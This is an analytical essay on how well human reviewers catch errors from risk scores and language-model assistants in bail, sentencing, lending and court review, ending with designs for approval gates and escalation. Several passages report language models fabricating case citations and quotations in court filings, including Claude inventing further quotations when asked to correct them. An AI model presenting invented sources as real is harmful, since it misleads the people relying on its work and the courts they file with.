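When courts assign cases to judges at random, a lenient judge's defendants should resemble a strict judge's. Researchers can therefore use the lenient judge's releases to estimate what some of the people detained by the strict judge would have done if released. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this method in 2018 to compare bail judges with their own algorithm. In their simulations, following the algorithm could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 percent without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9 percent without more crime. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge. Among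 high-risk defendants, they were most likely to release those whose current charge was minor.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of that 90% chose no better than at random. Accuracy is a fair test because the law required these judges to consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the sample at 62 judges, so about six would have done better than the algorithm.

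Those few judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked, which the less accurate judges also had. They were less likely to release defendants whose files showed aggravating circumstances or violent charges against an adult. The less accurate judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which wasn't a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

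Judges should not always defer to risk scores. A later analysis by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that decisions based on the PSA alone would have misclassified more defendants than the judges did, and would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily often. A judge who overrode the PSA was more likely to be right than one who overrode Kleinberg's tool.

Pretrial tools are also far from perfect. A systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six of them. AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to fail than to one who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5, so a judge with better information has plenty of room to improve on these tools' predictions.

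Outside bail, a judge may override a risk score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Virginia's judges were often lenient to young defendants despite their high scores. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still give him a shorter sentence because she thinks he deserves another chance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation in which Virginia's judges always followed the tool's diversion advice. Sentences became shorter and fewer people went to prison, but slightly more reoffended, so whether the result is an improvement depends on the purpose of sentencing.

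### Whether overrides differ by race

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports Albright's finding that Kentucky judges overrode the recommended default more harshly for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Judicial discretion therefore widened the racial gap in pretrial detention. In Virginia, race also predicted departures from the tool's advice, with longer sentences for Black defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest this may reflect bias against an out-group, though race could also be correlated with facts the researchers couldn't see.

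Reviewers can also narrow racial gaps. Lee and colleagues describe a study of child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. Relying on the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, but the workers' decisions reduced it to nine points.

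The evidence on courts doesn't establish a general pattern. The PSA trial found no effect on errors, either overall or in any racial group. A 2024 review of 21 articles found little evidence that risk tools affect racial groups differently, but it also reported that few of the studies were good.

A lender checking its own overrides should count them by race, with separate counts for overrides that approve applicants and those that deny them. Even if the model is fair, officers may treat applicants unequally, for example by forgiving a hospital-related gap in payments for white applicants with a score of 590 but not for Black applicants with the same score and a similar explanation. Equal override rates aren't necessarily the right target, however, because officers who are doing their job will override the model more often for a group whose risk it overstates.

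### What credit managers do with a score

Credit managers also often depart from scores. *Managers Versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) examined 37,449 ratings of 4,414 business borrowers at a large US bank between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard rated each borrower from 1 (very safe) to 15 (very risky), and a manager could change the rating before the bank decided on the loan.

Managers changed more than a third of the ratings of 9, the most common scorecard rating, usually against the borrower. They left 7,671 alone, moved 3,133 one or two steps towards "risky" and 1,304 one or two steps towards "safe". The bank judged these managers by how much risk it took on, while it judged the loan officers who found new clients by the number of deals. A manager rewarded for avoiding risk has little reason to argue for a safer rating.

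The adjustments also depended partly on which manager handled the file, and managers used their discretion less over the years. Harding and Vasconcelos say that the scorecard may have improved or that managers may have come to rely on it more. A bank worried about automation bias would need to respond to those two explanations in opposite ways.

The study didn't test whether the managers' adjustments made the ratings more accurate. The data contained only 359 defaults, partly because commercial lenders often renegotiate a troubled loan before it fails. Machine learning could predict a manager's final rating with more than 95 percent accuracy, mainly from financial figures. But the software was partly learning from human judgment, because the data included staff assessments of matters such as how a borrower's management had handled a downturn. The high accuracy therefore doesn't show that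 the managers added little of their own.

Harding and Vasconcelos also mention an experiment at another large bank, in which Carter and Hersh showed managers algorithmic predictions of how loans would perform. Most managers didn't change their beliefs, which means they relied on the predictions too little if the predictions were good.

These studies concern managers who know a business and its accounts. An officer who handles personal loans against a fixed cut-off of 620 has much less information, and Züger and colleagues found little empirical research on what people in that position do. A bank could learn more by assigning files to officers at random and using the bail researchers' method. Loans made by lenient officers would show how some of the applicants refused by strict ones might have performed.

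### The laboratory evidence

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. The first conclusion is better supported than the second, because judges could accept many wrong recommendations while also rejecting many correct ones. These errors could cancel out in the average, making the tool appear to have no effect.

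Experimenters can test directly for over-reliance by deciding in advance which recommendations will be wrong. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring automated recommendations were less likely to intervene on the least accurate ones. This is worse than intervening at random, which would stop bad recommendations as often as good ones.

Other experiments have found weaker effects. In a bail-tool experiment described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants changed their prediction in only seven percent of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. In another experiment, by Green and Chen, advice made participants more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm alone.

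In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to grant or deny parole. None were experts. The AI advice was simulated and was right exactly half the time, no better than chance. A participant who ignored it would have agreed with it in about 50 percent of cases, but the average agreement was 58.9 percent. That is the rate we would expect if participants followed the advice in about 18 percent of cases and ignored it in the rest.

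Participants were about as accurate with the advice (59.4 percent) as without it (60.2 percent). Following worthless advice in 18 percent of cases should have lowered their accuracy by just under two percentage points, but the experiment was too small to detect a loss of that size reliably, so the result doesn't show that following the advice was harmless.

The title refers to a different result, which is less convincing because chance alone could account for most or all of the improvement. The average gap in participants' accuracy between Black and white candidates shrank from 26.6 points without AI to 11.1 points when the advice came with a chart about the system's bias. Participants made only eight decisions in the first condition and 32 in the second, and smaller samples produce larger gaps by chance. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers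 weren't a problem, but an unbiased person who is right 60 percent of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over eight decisions and about 14 over 32.

### Experts and paid participants

Expertise could explain the difference between courts and laboratories. Judges have training, experience and a reputation to protect, while Prolific participants are paid about £11.50 an hour to make decisions about a fictional prisoner.

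The best field evidence for this explanation comes from a college admissions experiment that Lee and colleagues ran at a selective US university. They built two models that were about equally accurate but scored 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants differently on a scale of one to ten. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. Where the scores differed, usually by one or two points, officers admitted about 4.4 percent of applicants when they saw the higher score and 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one.

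That difference could easily be due to chance. But the experiment can't rule out an increase of about one percentage point, which would mean roughly a quarter more admissions. The university also used the scores to help officers direct their attention, with no cut-off and no recommendation to admit or reject. At the hypothetical bank, by contrast, a change in score from 590 to 625 would turn a recommended refusal into an approval.

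Expertise doesn't explain the rest of the evidence very well. Kentucky's judges were experts, and a recommendation influenced them a good deal. The laypeople who changed seven percent of their predictions showed little deference. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that studies of domain experts also have conflicting results on automation bias, even when the software gives the experts a similar amount of help.

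The information available to the reviewer may matter at least as much. Admissions officers had essays and recommendation letters, while the parole participants had little more than a photograph, basic personal details and a short criminal record, so they had few grounds for rejecting the advice. A loan officer who can open the whole credit file is more like the admissions officers, but one who sees only the score and the cut-off is closer to the parole participants, however long she has worked in lending.

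None of these studies gave professionals and paid participants the same files with the same wrong advice, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the people and how much from the task. A bank shouldn't assume that experience keeps its staff from following wrong advice.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green draws the harsher conclusion that people generally can't provide the oversight that policies expect of them, so requiring it makes flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can buy a questionable tool, say that a person makes the final decision, and let that person take the blame when the tool fails. Green would require the agency to justify using the tool, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit the justification and the evidence to public review.

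His objection holds even if reviewers aren't too deferential. If bail judges override a good algorithm at random, or more harshly for Black defendants, their discretion isn't a safeguard either.

But some reviewers do correct their tools' errors. Besides the Allegheny County results, Lee and colleagues cite a study of child-welfare hotline workers who were less likely to follow a score when the system had displayed it incorrectly, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Removing those workers because people perform badly in experiments would have made the decisions worse without fixing the software.

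This reply refutes the claim that human oversight can't work, but Green's demand for evidence still holds. The success of reviewers in Pennsylvania is very little evidence of how a bank's own officers will perform. It is harder to say what evidence an organisation could have before it adopts a tool. Laboratory experiments are an uncertain guide to how professionals behave, so a limited trial with the actual reviewers and real files would be more informative.

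Good results from such a trial wouldn't justify leaving a known fault in place. If a bank learns that its model confuses applicants who have common names, it should fix the model even if its officers catch most of the mistakes.

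## Do reviewers catch errors in language-model output?

In a trial that used real court files, people reviewing a language model's recommendations caught most of its mistakes but accepted some on questions that people working without the model answered correctly. Unlike a loan officer judging a score of 590, these reviewers were checking facts they could find in the file, such as whether a debt collector had asked for more money than its complaint mentioned.

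Outside the trial, more than 2,000 court decisions describe AI errors that nobody stopped before filing. These decisions show that errors get past lawyers, but they don't measure how often this happens.

### Default judgments in Los Angeles

If a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can enter a default judgment, and the creditor wins without a trial. Defendants in Los Angeles respond in only 6 percent of debt-collection cases, so the court's staff are often the only people who check the creditor's papers for mistakes. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* that the court sends its staff as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year. Its research attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each, and in that time must check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file of about 55 pages.

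Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to a company that buys old debts. Four percent had a defect that should have barred judgment, such as a claim filed after the legal deadline. In 10 percent the court should have awarded less, and in 32 percent the company should have had to amend its papers first. If the 4 percent rate held across all 30,000 requests, the court would be entering about 1,200 judgments a year that it should have refused. The human process against which AI would be compared therefore already misses many defects.

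The researchers then built an assistant for the court's staff. For each requirement, the software retrieves the most relevant pages, and a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4.1) picks out the passages and tables that bear on the question. The software discards any passage it can't find in the file, which should keep invented quotations away from the reviewer. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation, and the reviewer can click through to the original page. The model can still draw the wrong conclusion from a real passage or miss a page that matters.

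### The trial with law students

Sixty-six law students took part in the trial. After 80 minutes of training, designed with one of the court's attorneys, each student reviewed 12 files and decided whether each met seven requirements. The researchers randomly assigned students to work with or without the assistant, and compared 204 file reviews from each group.

Students were about 94 percent accurate with the assistant and 88 percent without it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points (given in the paper's abstract as a relative gain of 6.0 percent). They were also 25.9 percent faster with it, taking about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49.

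The accuracy figure is a poor measure of how many defects the students caught, because most files met most of the requirements. Each group gave 1,428 answers, and only 89 of them should have been "not satisfied". Answering "satisfied" every time would have been 93.8 percent accurate, about as accurate as the students who had the assistant.

Recall, the share of real defects that a reviewer catches, is more useful here. For checking whether the amount requested matched the complaint, recall rose from 0.61 without the assistant to 0.94 with it, which is six more catches among only 18 defects. For checking whether the evidence supported the debtor's address, it fell from 0.68 to 0.63, which is one fewer catch among 19. The paper describes both changes as differences of one or two cases, but the rise was six cases by its own figures.

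The published rates are precise enough to estimate how many answers they are based on. A false alarm here means that a student marked a requirement "not satisfied" when the file met it.

| Requirement | Real defects | Caught without / with assistant | False alarms without / with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and filing deadline | 32 | 29 / 31 | 42 / 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 / 12 | 25 / 9 |
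| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 11 / 17 | 13 / 18 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 11 / 12 | 26 / 9 |
| Who has owned the debt | 6 | 3 / 3 | 22 / 11 |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 0 | – | 10 / 4 |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | – | 7 / 3 |
| **Total** | **89** | **67 / 75** | **145 / 77** |

Students with the assistant made 76 fewer mistakes, 68 of them false alarms. They missed 14 defects instead of 22, and most of that improvement came from a single requirement. The overall difference in missed defects is small enough that it could be due to chance.

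Accuracy and recall can move in opposite directions. For the address, accuracy rose from 85 to 92 percent although students caught one fewer defect. For the amount requested, students caught six more defects, but accuracy rose only from 90 to 91 percent because they also raised more false alarms.

A false alarm delays a company that may well be owed the money, while a missed defect can let the company take wages from someone whose debt is too old to collect. The audit found defects serious enough to bar judgment in 4 percent of cases. Students caught eight of 11 defects of this kind without the assistant and nine of 11 with it. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the assistant reduces unnecessary rejections, but much weaker evidence that it would prevent the worst judgments.

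The address result is also relevant to the stranger's phone bill in the loan applicant's file. An officer would catch the bill by comparing names and addresses across documents. The students, using the assistant, missed seven of 19 defects in a similar task.

### When the assistant was wrong

About 100 of the 1,428 recommendations the assistant gave students were wrong, and none of these errors were planted. Worledge and colleagues found that students corrected most of them. But on each requirement, there were typically a few cases in which students accepted a wrong recommendation and students without the assistant answered correctly.

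The students also seem to have rejected many correct recommendations. If they had corrected more than half of the assistant's 100 or so mistakes and followed it everywhere else, they would have made at most about 50 mistakes. They made 91, so they must have overturned roughly 40 correct recommendations. Like the judges and credit managers who override risk scores, they overrode recommendations often, and many of their overrides were wrong.

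As a result, the students with the assistant were only about one percentage point more accurate than the assistant alone, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. On the amount requested, the assistant alone did slightly better (93 percent against 91). These results are weak support for having a person check every recommendation to improve accuracy. A court has other reasons to want a person to check, including that somebody has to answer for the judgment.

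### How far the results carry over to a court

The students were new to this work, while the court's attorneys often have months of experience and hundreds of cases behind them. But the students were much more willing to reject a request. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none on the grounds covered by the audit, although six had a defect that should have barred judgment. The students may have been more willing to reject requests because they worked through an explicit checklist of requirements, which isn't standard at the court. The court could use a checklist without AI, so it would be worth finding out how much of the improvement it could get from that alone.

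The students had up to ten minutes per file, compared with the court's average of four, but they may have used much less than ten. If the recorded times include all their reading, a student with the assistant took a little over four minutes for all seven requirements, at 37 seconds each, and a student without it took nearly six. A strict four-minute limit would probably make unaided reviewers miss more, which might make the assistant look better, but it might also make assisted reviewers accept more of the assistant's mistakes. The trial didn't test either effect.

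When a student ran out of time, the website marked any unfinished requirement "satisfied", so a defect the student never reached counted as missed. Students without the assistant were slower, so this rule may have lowered their recall more, though it would also have prevented some of their false alarms.

The answer key is another source of uncertainty, because some of the mistakes counted against the trial's students may be errors in the key. Law student research assistants wrote it, with three of them judging each requirement and the majority deciding. On the filing deadline, where the trial's students made the most mistakes, the research assistants agreed with each other only 88 percent of the time.

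The session lasted four hours, which is too short to show whether reviewers check less carefully after weeks of mostly correct recommendations. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court that could show this.

### Other experiments with lawyers and law students

Earlier experiments, three of which Worledge and colleagues summarise, provide more evidence about speed than about catching errors. In one, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave 59 law students drafting assignments and found that access to GPT-4 saved a lot of time, with little or no change in the quality of the work. This is reassuring about the typical draft, but average quality can stay the same while a few drafts get much worse, and those are the drafts that get lawyers into trouble.

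Nielsen and colleagues (2024) had 206 law students work with legal complaints. When AI highlighted parts of the text, the students took 30 percent less time with no measured loss of quality. When it gave them summaries alone, they were neither faster nor better. This may be because highlighting keeps readers in the original text, while careful readers of a summary still have to check it against the original. If so, the bank's credit-file summaries may save less time than the bank expects, at least for officers who open the file.

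Tan and colleagues (2025) tested a model that helps with dataset licences. The four software lawyers who tried it saved substantial time, but the study didn't measure the change in accuracy.

As summarised, none of these three experiments measured how often people caught wrong output, and none involved financial analysts, accountants or advisers. The Los Angeles trial is the closest of the four to finance, because the students compared dates, balances and names across account records. It is a poorer guide to an adviser checking a draft letter that recommends a fund, because the adviser can't look up in the client's file whether the recommendation is suitable.

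Tests of the software alone measure how often it makes errors, not how often reviewers catch them. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated, or gave false or unsupported answers, between 17 and 33 percent of the time. Those are 2024 products, and newer ones may do better. How many wrong answers go out also depends on the lawyers' review. If a tool made an error in 20 percent of its answers, 2 percent of the answers would go out wrong if lawyers missed a tenth of those errors, and 10 percent if they missed half.

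### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who teaches legal data analysis, started a public list of AI errors in court cases in April 2025. It listed 1,600 cases from 35 countries in June 2026, according to the Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), and 2,334 by 23 November, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

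Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions, generally only those in which the court found or implied that somebody had relied on false AI-generated material, usually fabricated citations. Some of these decisions imposed a fine, and others only a warning.

Most of the people caught weren't lawyers. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in October 2026, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. In some of the 587, no review took place, so they don't show that review failed. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, found that a lawyer had used AI to draft most or all of a reply brief and then failed to verify it.

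The list can't give an error rate, partly because it is incomplete. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many fabricated citations go unnoticed, that judges don't mention every one they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find online.

A complete list wouldn't show how often lawyers miss errors, because nobody has counted all the AI-assisted filings. We would also need to know how many faulty drafts lawyers received, including those they corrected. Suppose 500 lawyers each receive a draft with a fabricated citation, 450 catch it, and judges write about ten of the 50 that get through. The list gains ten entries, and the lawyers caught 90 percent of the errors. If only 60 lawyers had received such a draft and ten had caught it, 50 would again get through and the list could gain the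 same ten entries, but the lawyers would have caught only 17 percent.

For the same reason, the list can't be used to rank the tools. Stanford CIS analysed the cases up to October 2025, excluding those where people represented themselves, and found that ChatGPT was involved in half of the cases where a tool was identified. That could be because more lawyers use ChatGPT.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. The latest figures will probably rise, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. The list grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, so at least 33 of them date from before October.

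Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. Use of AI doesn't seem to have fallen. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. If lawyers are filing more AI-assisted briefs and judges are finding fewer fabrications in them, the fabrication rate has probably dropped. But we can't tell from the list whether models invent fewer cases or lawyers check more carefully. The list also reveals little about arguments that Hicks describes as quietly hurting the client, because a judge has no reason to call a weak argument a fabrication.

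### The Louisiana lawyer's second draft

Some court decisions describe the review. In a Louisiana case, a man sued Lowe's after tripping over a security cable in one of its stores, and his lawyer used the chatbot Claude to write a brief about what evidence the jury could hear. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) quotes the judge's account. A law clerk reviewed the draft and found invented quotations. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version, which contained more invented material, without reviewing it.

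The judge in *Herbert Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC* came across the problem while deciding the motion. The brief cited two real cases for a rule about earlier settlements and verdicts, but neither discussed the subject (Edwards, 2026), so he checked the other citations. If those two cases had supported the rule, he might never have checked the rest, and *Brooks* wouldn't be on Charlotin's list.

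He found seven quotations that didn't appear in the decisions cited for them. Some were whole sentences that the court had never written. Two differed from the real text by a single word. One had "policy" instead of "purpose", and the other had "tortfeasor" instead of "defendant". A lawyer who skimmed the opinions could easily have missed these single-word changes.

The clerk did a reviewer's job, at least for the errors he or she reported. But when the lawyer asked Claude to fix those errors, he got new text that the clerk had never seen. The lawyer could have looked up the real quotations and typed them himself, or sent the second draft back to the clerk. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The lawyer has promised that "a human with a law degree" will now check every citation and quotation as the last step before filing.

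## Building the review step

An officer can catch the stranger's phone bill only if the software shows her the file before the refusal letter goes out. Three research designs show how a platform could do this. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a prototype that assembles evidence about loan applicants. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (Sinha, Ranganathan et al., 2026) describes a design that uses a language model to sort documents in lawsuits. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) presents Cognitive Core, a general platform for institutional decisions such as insurance appeals.

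### One application from start to finish

Suppose the bank runs the 590 application through a platform that combines parts of all three. The bank first has to decide what the software may do. Here it may recommend a refusal but not send one, and the surest way to enforce that is to give it no access to the system that sends letters. CredWise similarly lets its database tool read approved tables but not change or delete anything. Before starting each task, the discovery system estimates the chance that its tools and permissions are enough, and it passes the task to a lawyer if that chance is below 70 percent.

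The software then retrieves the credit file and the relevant parts of the lending policy. Mistakes here are hard to spot later, because the officer won't look for a hospital letter she doesn't know exists. In a small test, CredWise's best search method ranked the right policy section first for 26 of 28 questions, though the policy had only nine sections.

The officer next sees the recommendation and its evidence. CredWise keeps the scoring model's output, passages from the lending policy and statistics on past loans separate, and adds a summary that draws on all three. For the applicant who scored 590, the officer would see the items that lowered the score most, the passage that sets the cut-off at 620, and perhaps the default rate among similar borrowers. If the summary called the applicant unreliable, the officer could see that the word came from neither the scoring model nor the policy.

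To find uncertain cases that need a closer look, the discovery system has its model classify each document ten times, and if the answers disagree enough, a lawyer decides. This can't catch a mistake that the model makes all ten times. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) gives a reason to expect such mistakes. A language model told to solve a tax problem with contradictory facts calculated a confident answer, but it reported the conflict when asked separately to check the same facts. A bank could add a separate check like this before the officer opens the file, which might reveal that the phone company's customer lives at a different address from the applicant.

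Cognitive Core has the strictest approval step. It sorts cases into four tiers. In the lower two, the decision takes effect at once, and reviewers may sample cases afterwards. In the upper two, called "gate" and "hold", the case stops. A gated case can't continue until a reviewer with the right authority approves it, and the software treats any attempt to skip this approval as an error.

But a language model helps choose the tier, so it also helps decide whether anyone reviews its work. The model can raise a case above the default tier but can't lower it below that, and Seck sets the default to the lowest tier. A bank that wants an officer to approve every refusal should set the default for refusals to "gate". It also has to decide what happens when the officer misses her deadline, because she is only on the loop if the case can continue without her.

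The discovery system does a trial run of actions before releasing them and blocks any that would break certain rules, for example by sending a lawyers-only document to someone who isn't a lawyer. With uploads to outside services, the system may detect a violation only after the upload and then try to reverse it. That helps little if the other side has already read the document, and a refusal letter is just as hard to take back.

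The last check should also confirm that the letter going out is the one the officer approved. In the Louisiana case, a clerk reviewed one draft and the lawyer filed another. Under a rule that any later change cancels the approval, the second draft would have gone back to the clerk.

### What the designers tested

Tiwari tested CredWise's scoring model on real loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. The model flagged 22,091 of 56,311 loans made in 2018 as likely defaults, but 16,342 of those borrowers (74 percent) repaid. It missed 3,118 of the 8,867 borrowers who defaulted. That many false alarms may still make commercial sense, as they did at a score of 590. But the model's probabilities were only slightly more accurate than giving every borrower the average default rate, so an officer with better information would have plenty to add. Tiwari tried the full package of evidence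 on one applicant and didn't test it with reviewers.

In US lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents but can withhold privileged ones, such as confidential legal advice. A party that hands one over by mistake may lose the privilege. Sinha and colleagues simulated how many privileged documents would be missed at different levels of escalation, using 5,000 synthetic documents that two lawyers had labelled.

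| Arrangement | Documents sent to a lawyer | Privileged documents wrongly cleared, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0% | 83 |
| Escalate only the most uncertain | 12.4% | 51 |
| Escalate more | 23.7% | 32 |
| Escalate nearly half | 47.9% | 17 |
| Lawyer reviews everything | 100% | 4 |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that having lawyers review only 23.7 percent of the documents would save about 76 percent of their hours at a risk "comparable" to full manual review. By their own figures, though, it would let through eight times as many privileged documents as full manual review. The benefit of sending more documents to lawyers also falls quickly. Sending the first eighth prevents 32 mistakes per 1,000 privileged documents, while going from about a quarter to nearly half prevents only 15 more. They leave a study with working lawyers to future research.

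Cognitive Core's main test used 11 appeals against health insurers' refusals to pay for treatment. Seck chose them to expose the kinds of error the platform should prevent, and doesn't present them as real patients' cases. The paper reports that Cognitive Core decided 10 correctly, compared with 6 and 5 for two simpler systems made of one or two prompts, but its case-by-case table shows 9, 5 and 4.

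Seck puts more weight on the fact that the platform stopped both of its wrong decisions for human review. However, it stopped seven of the 11 cases. Stopping seven at random would have caught both errors 38 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence that the platform can detect its own errors. Seck also ran a loan-modification case as a demonstration, which the platform processed for nearly 11 minutes before stopping for approval.

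These tests measure some aspects of the software, but not whether a person using it would notice a mistake. A bank has to look at experiments on the individual parts of the reviewer's screen to find that out.

### Order and delay

A platform can show the officer the recommendation at the start, or hide it until she has recorded her own view. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested both designs on 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to commit to a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. They took no longer over the task, but found the advice less useful and were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

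Asking for the officer's judgment first should therefore reduce over-reliance, but she may also hold on to a wrong first impression. It makes more sense when the tool is often wrong or the reviewer knows things the tool doesn't. The reviewer also needs enough material to form a view before seeing the tool's output. An officer can do this from the whole credit file before seeing the score of 590. A lawyer can't judge a citation he hasn't seen, but he could list the authorities he expects and compare the list with the draft.

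*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested order and delay on 199 people making decisions about nutrition. Some made their own choice first, some had to wait for the recommendation, and others saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation straight away. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a bank that picks its screen by asking officers which they prefer may pick a less effective one.

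A delay also uses up time that the reviewer might spend better. A 30-second pause on each of the Los Angeles court's 30,000 annual requests for default judgment would add 250 hours a year. Most of that time is wasted unless reviewers read the file while they wait.

### Explanations and quotations

An explanation often makes a reviewer less likely to spot a bad recommendation. Worledge and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations increased over-reliance on wrong advice. In one of them, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not the recommendation was correct. Their tasks included questions from the American law school admission test.

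Persuasive explanations have this effect partly because a language model can write a good argument for a wrong answer. Suppose the officer reads: "The applicant has left a phone account unpaid for seven months, which suggests difficulty with regular commitments." The conclusion follows from the premise, but the premise is false because the bill belongs to someone else. If she checks only the reasoning, she will agree with it. Reading the explanation can also feel like a review, so she may see less need to open the file. The explanation also may not describe how the model reached its answer, so she can't rely on it to show that the process was sound.

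By contrast, if the screen quotes the line from the phone company's record with the customer's name and address, and links to the page, the officer can see that the address is wrong. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made participants rely more on a language model's answers, right or wrong, but that participants relied less on the wrong answers when the model also gave sources.

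The effort of checking seems to explain much of this. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. People were more willing to check the AI when checking took less effort compared with doing the task themselves, or when a right answer earned them more. An officer with 60 files to clear makes a similar calculation. If the quotation is on her screen, she will probably read it, but if she has to open a 55-page file and search for it, she may settle for the explanation.

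The software chooses which passages to quote, so quotations, like a summary, can leave out the hospital letter. The officer needs a quick way to open the rest of the file and a reason to read it, such as a required question about whether anything in the file counts against the recommendation.

### Confidence figures and warnings

A confidence figure is meant to help the reviewer decide which cases to check more closely, so it has to be accurate. For the one applicant on whom Tiwari tried the full CredWise package, the model's raw output was a 90 percent chance of default. After calibration, which adjusts predicted probabilities to match how often borrowers default, it was 61 percent. The recommendation is the same at both figures, but an officer who sees 90 percent will probably feel less need to check it than one who sees 61.

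Even good confidence figures may not improve decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people predict, with help from an AI, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Showing the AI's confidence helped participants judge when to trust it, but their final predictions didn't become more accurate. One likely reason is that they had no information the AI lacked, so they couldn't give a better answer when its confidence was low.

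Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare two ways of handling uncertain predictions under UK law. The bank can withhold them, so that the officer decides unaided, or it can show them with a yellow warning flag. They measure uncertainty as entropy. If the model gives a probability *p* of default, the entropy is

*H* = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*).

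This is 0 when the model is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is 50 percent.

That works for a model that predicts the more likely outcome, but it is poorly suited to lending. In the earlier example, one in six applicants with a score of 590 defaults, and the bank breaks even at one in seven. An applicant with that score is a close call, yet the entropy of her prediction is only 0.65. If the bank set the warning at 0.9, it would miss her and flag applicants with a default risk between about 32 and 68 percent, all of whom it should clearly refuse. A lender would do better to flag scores near the cut-off and files with little or conflicting information.

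Withholding uncertain predictions also carries a legal risk. Predictions are often less certain for people from groups with shorter or patchier credit records, so those applicants would go to slower manual review more often. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could amount to unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. They consider a warning flag legally safer, because officers still see the prediction for every applicant, but they don't claim that it leads to better decisions. People often struggle to interpret uncertainty, and an officer who sees a flag has no information about whether the applicant will repay beyond what the model used. The flag is most useful if it names something the officer can look up, such as "two addresses on file".

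### When careful review doesn't fit

These features help only if the reviewer has time to use them. The Los Angeles court averages four minutes per request, which adds up to 2,000 hours a year for 30,000 requests. In a study by Worledge and colleagues, trained research assistants who applied written guidelines to the same kind of case averaged 14.1 minutes. At that pace, the court would need 7,050 hours a year, 5,050 more than it spends now.

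| Approach | Hours a year | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Four minutes on every case | 2,000 | Misses many defects |
| 14.1 minutes on every case | 7,050 | Needs 5,050 more hours |
| 14.1 minutes on a random 28 percent | 2,000 | Nobody reviews the other 21,500 cases |
| Seven requirements per case, at the pace of the assisted students | 2,160 | Relies partly on the software |

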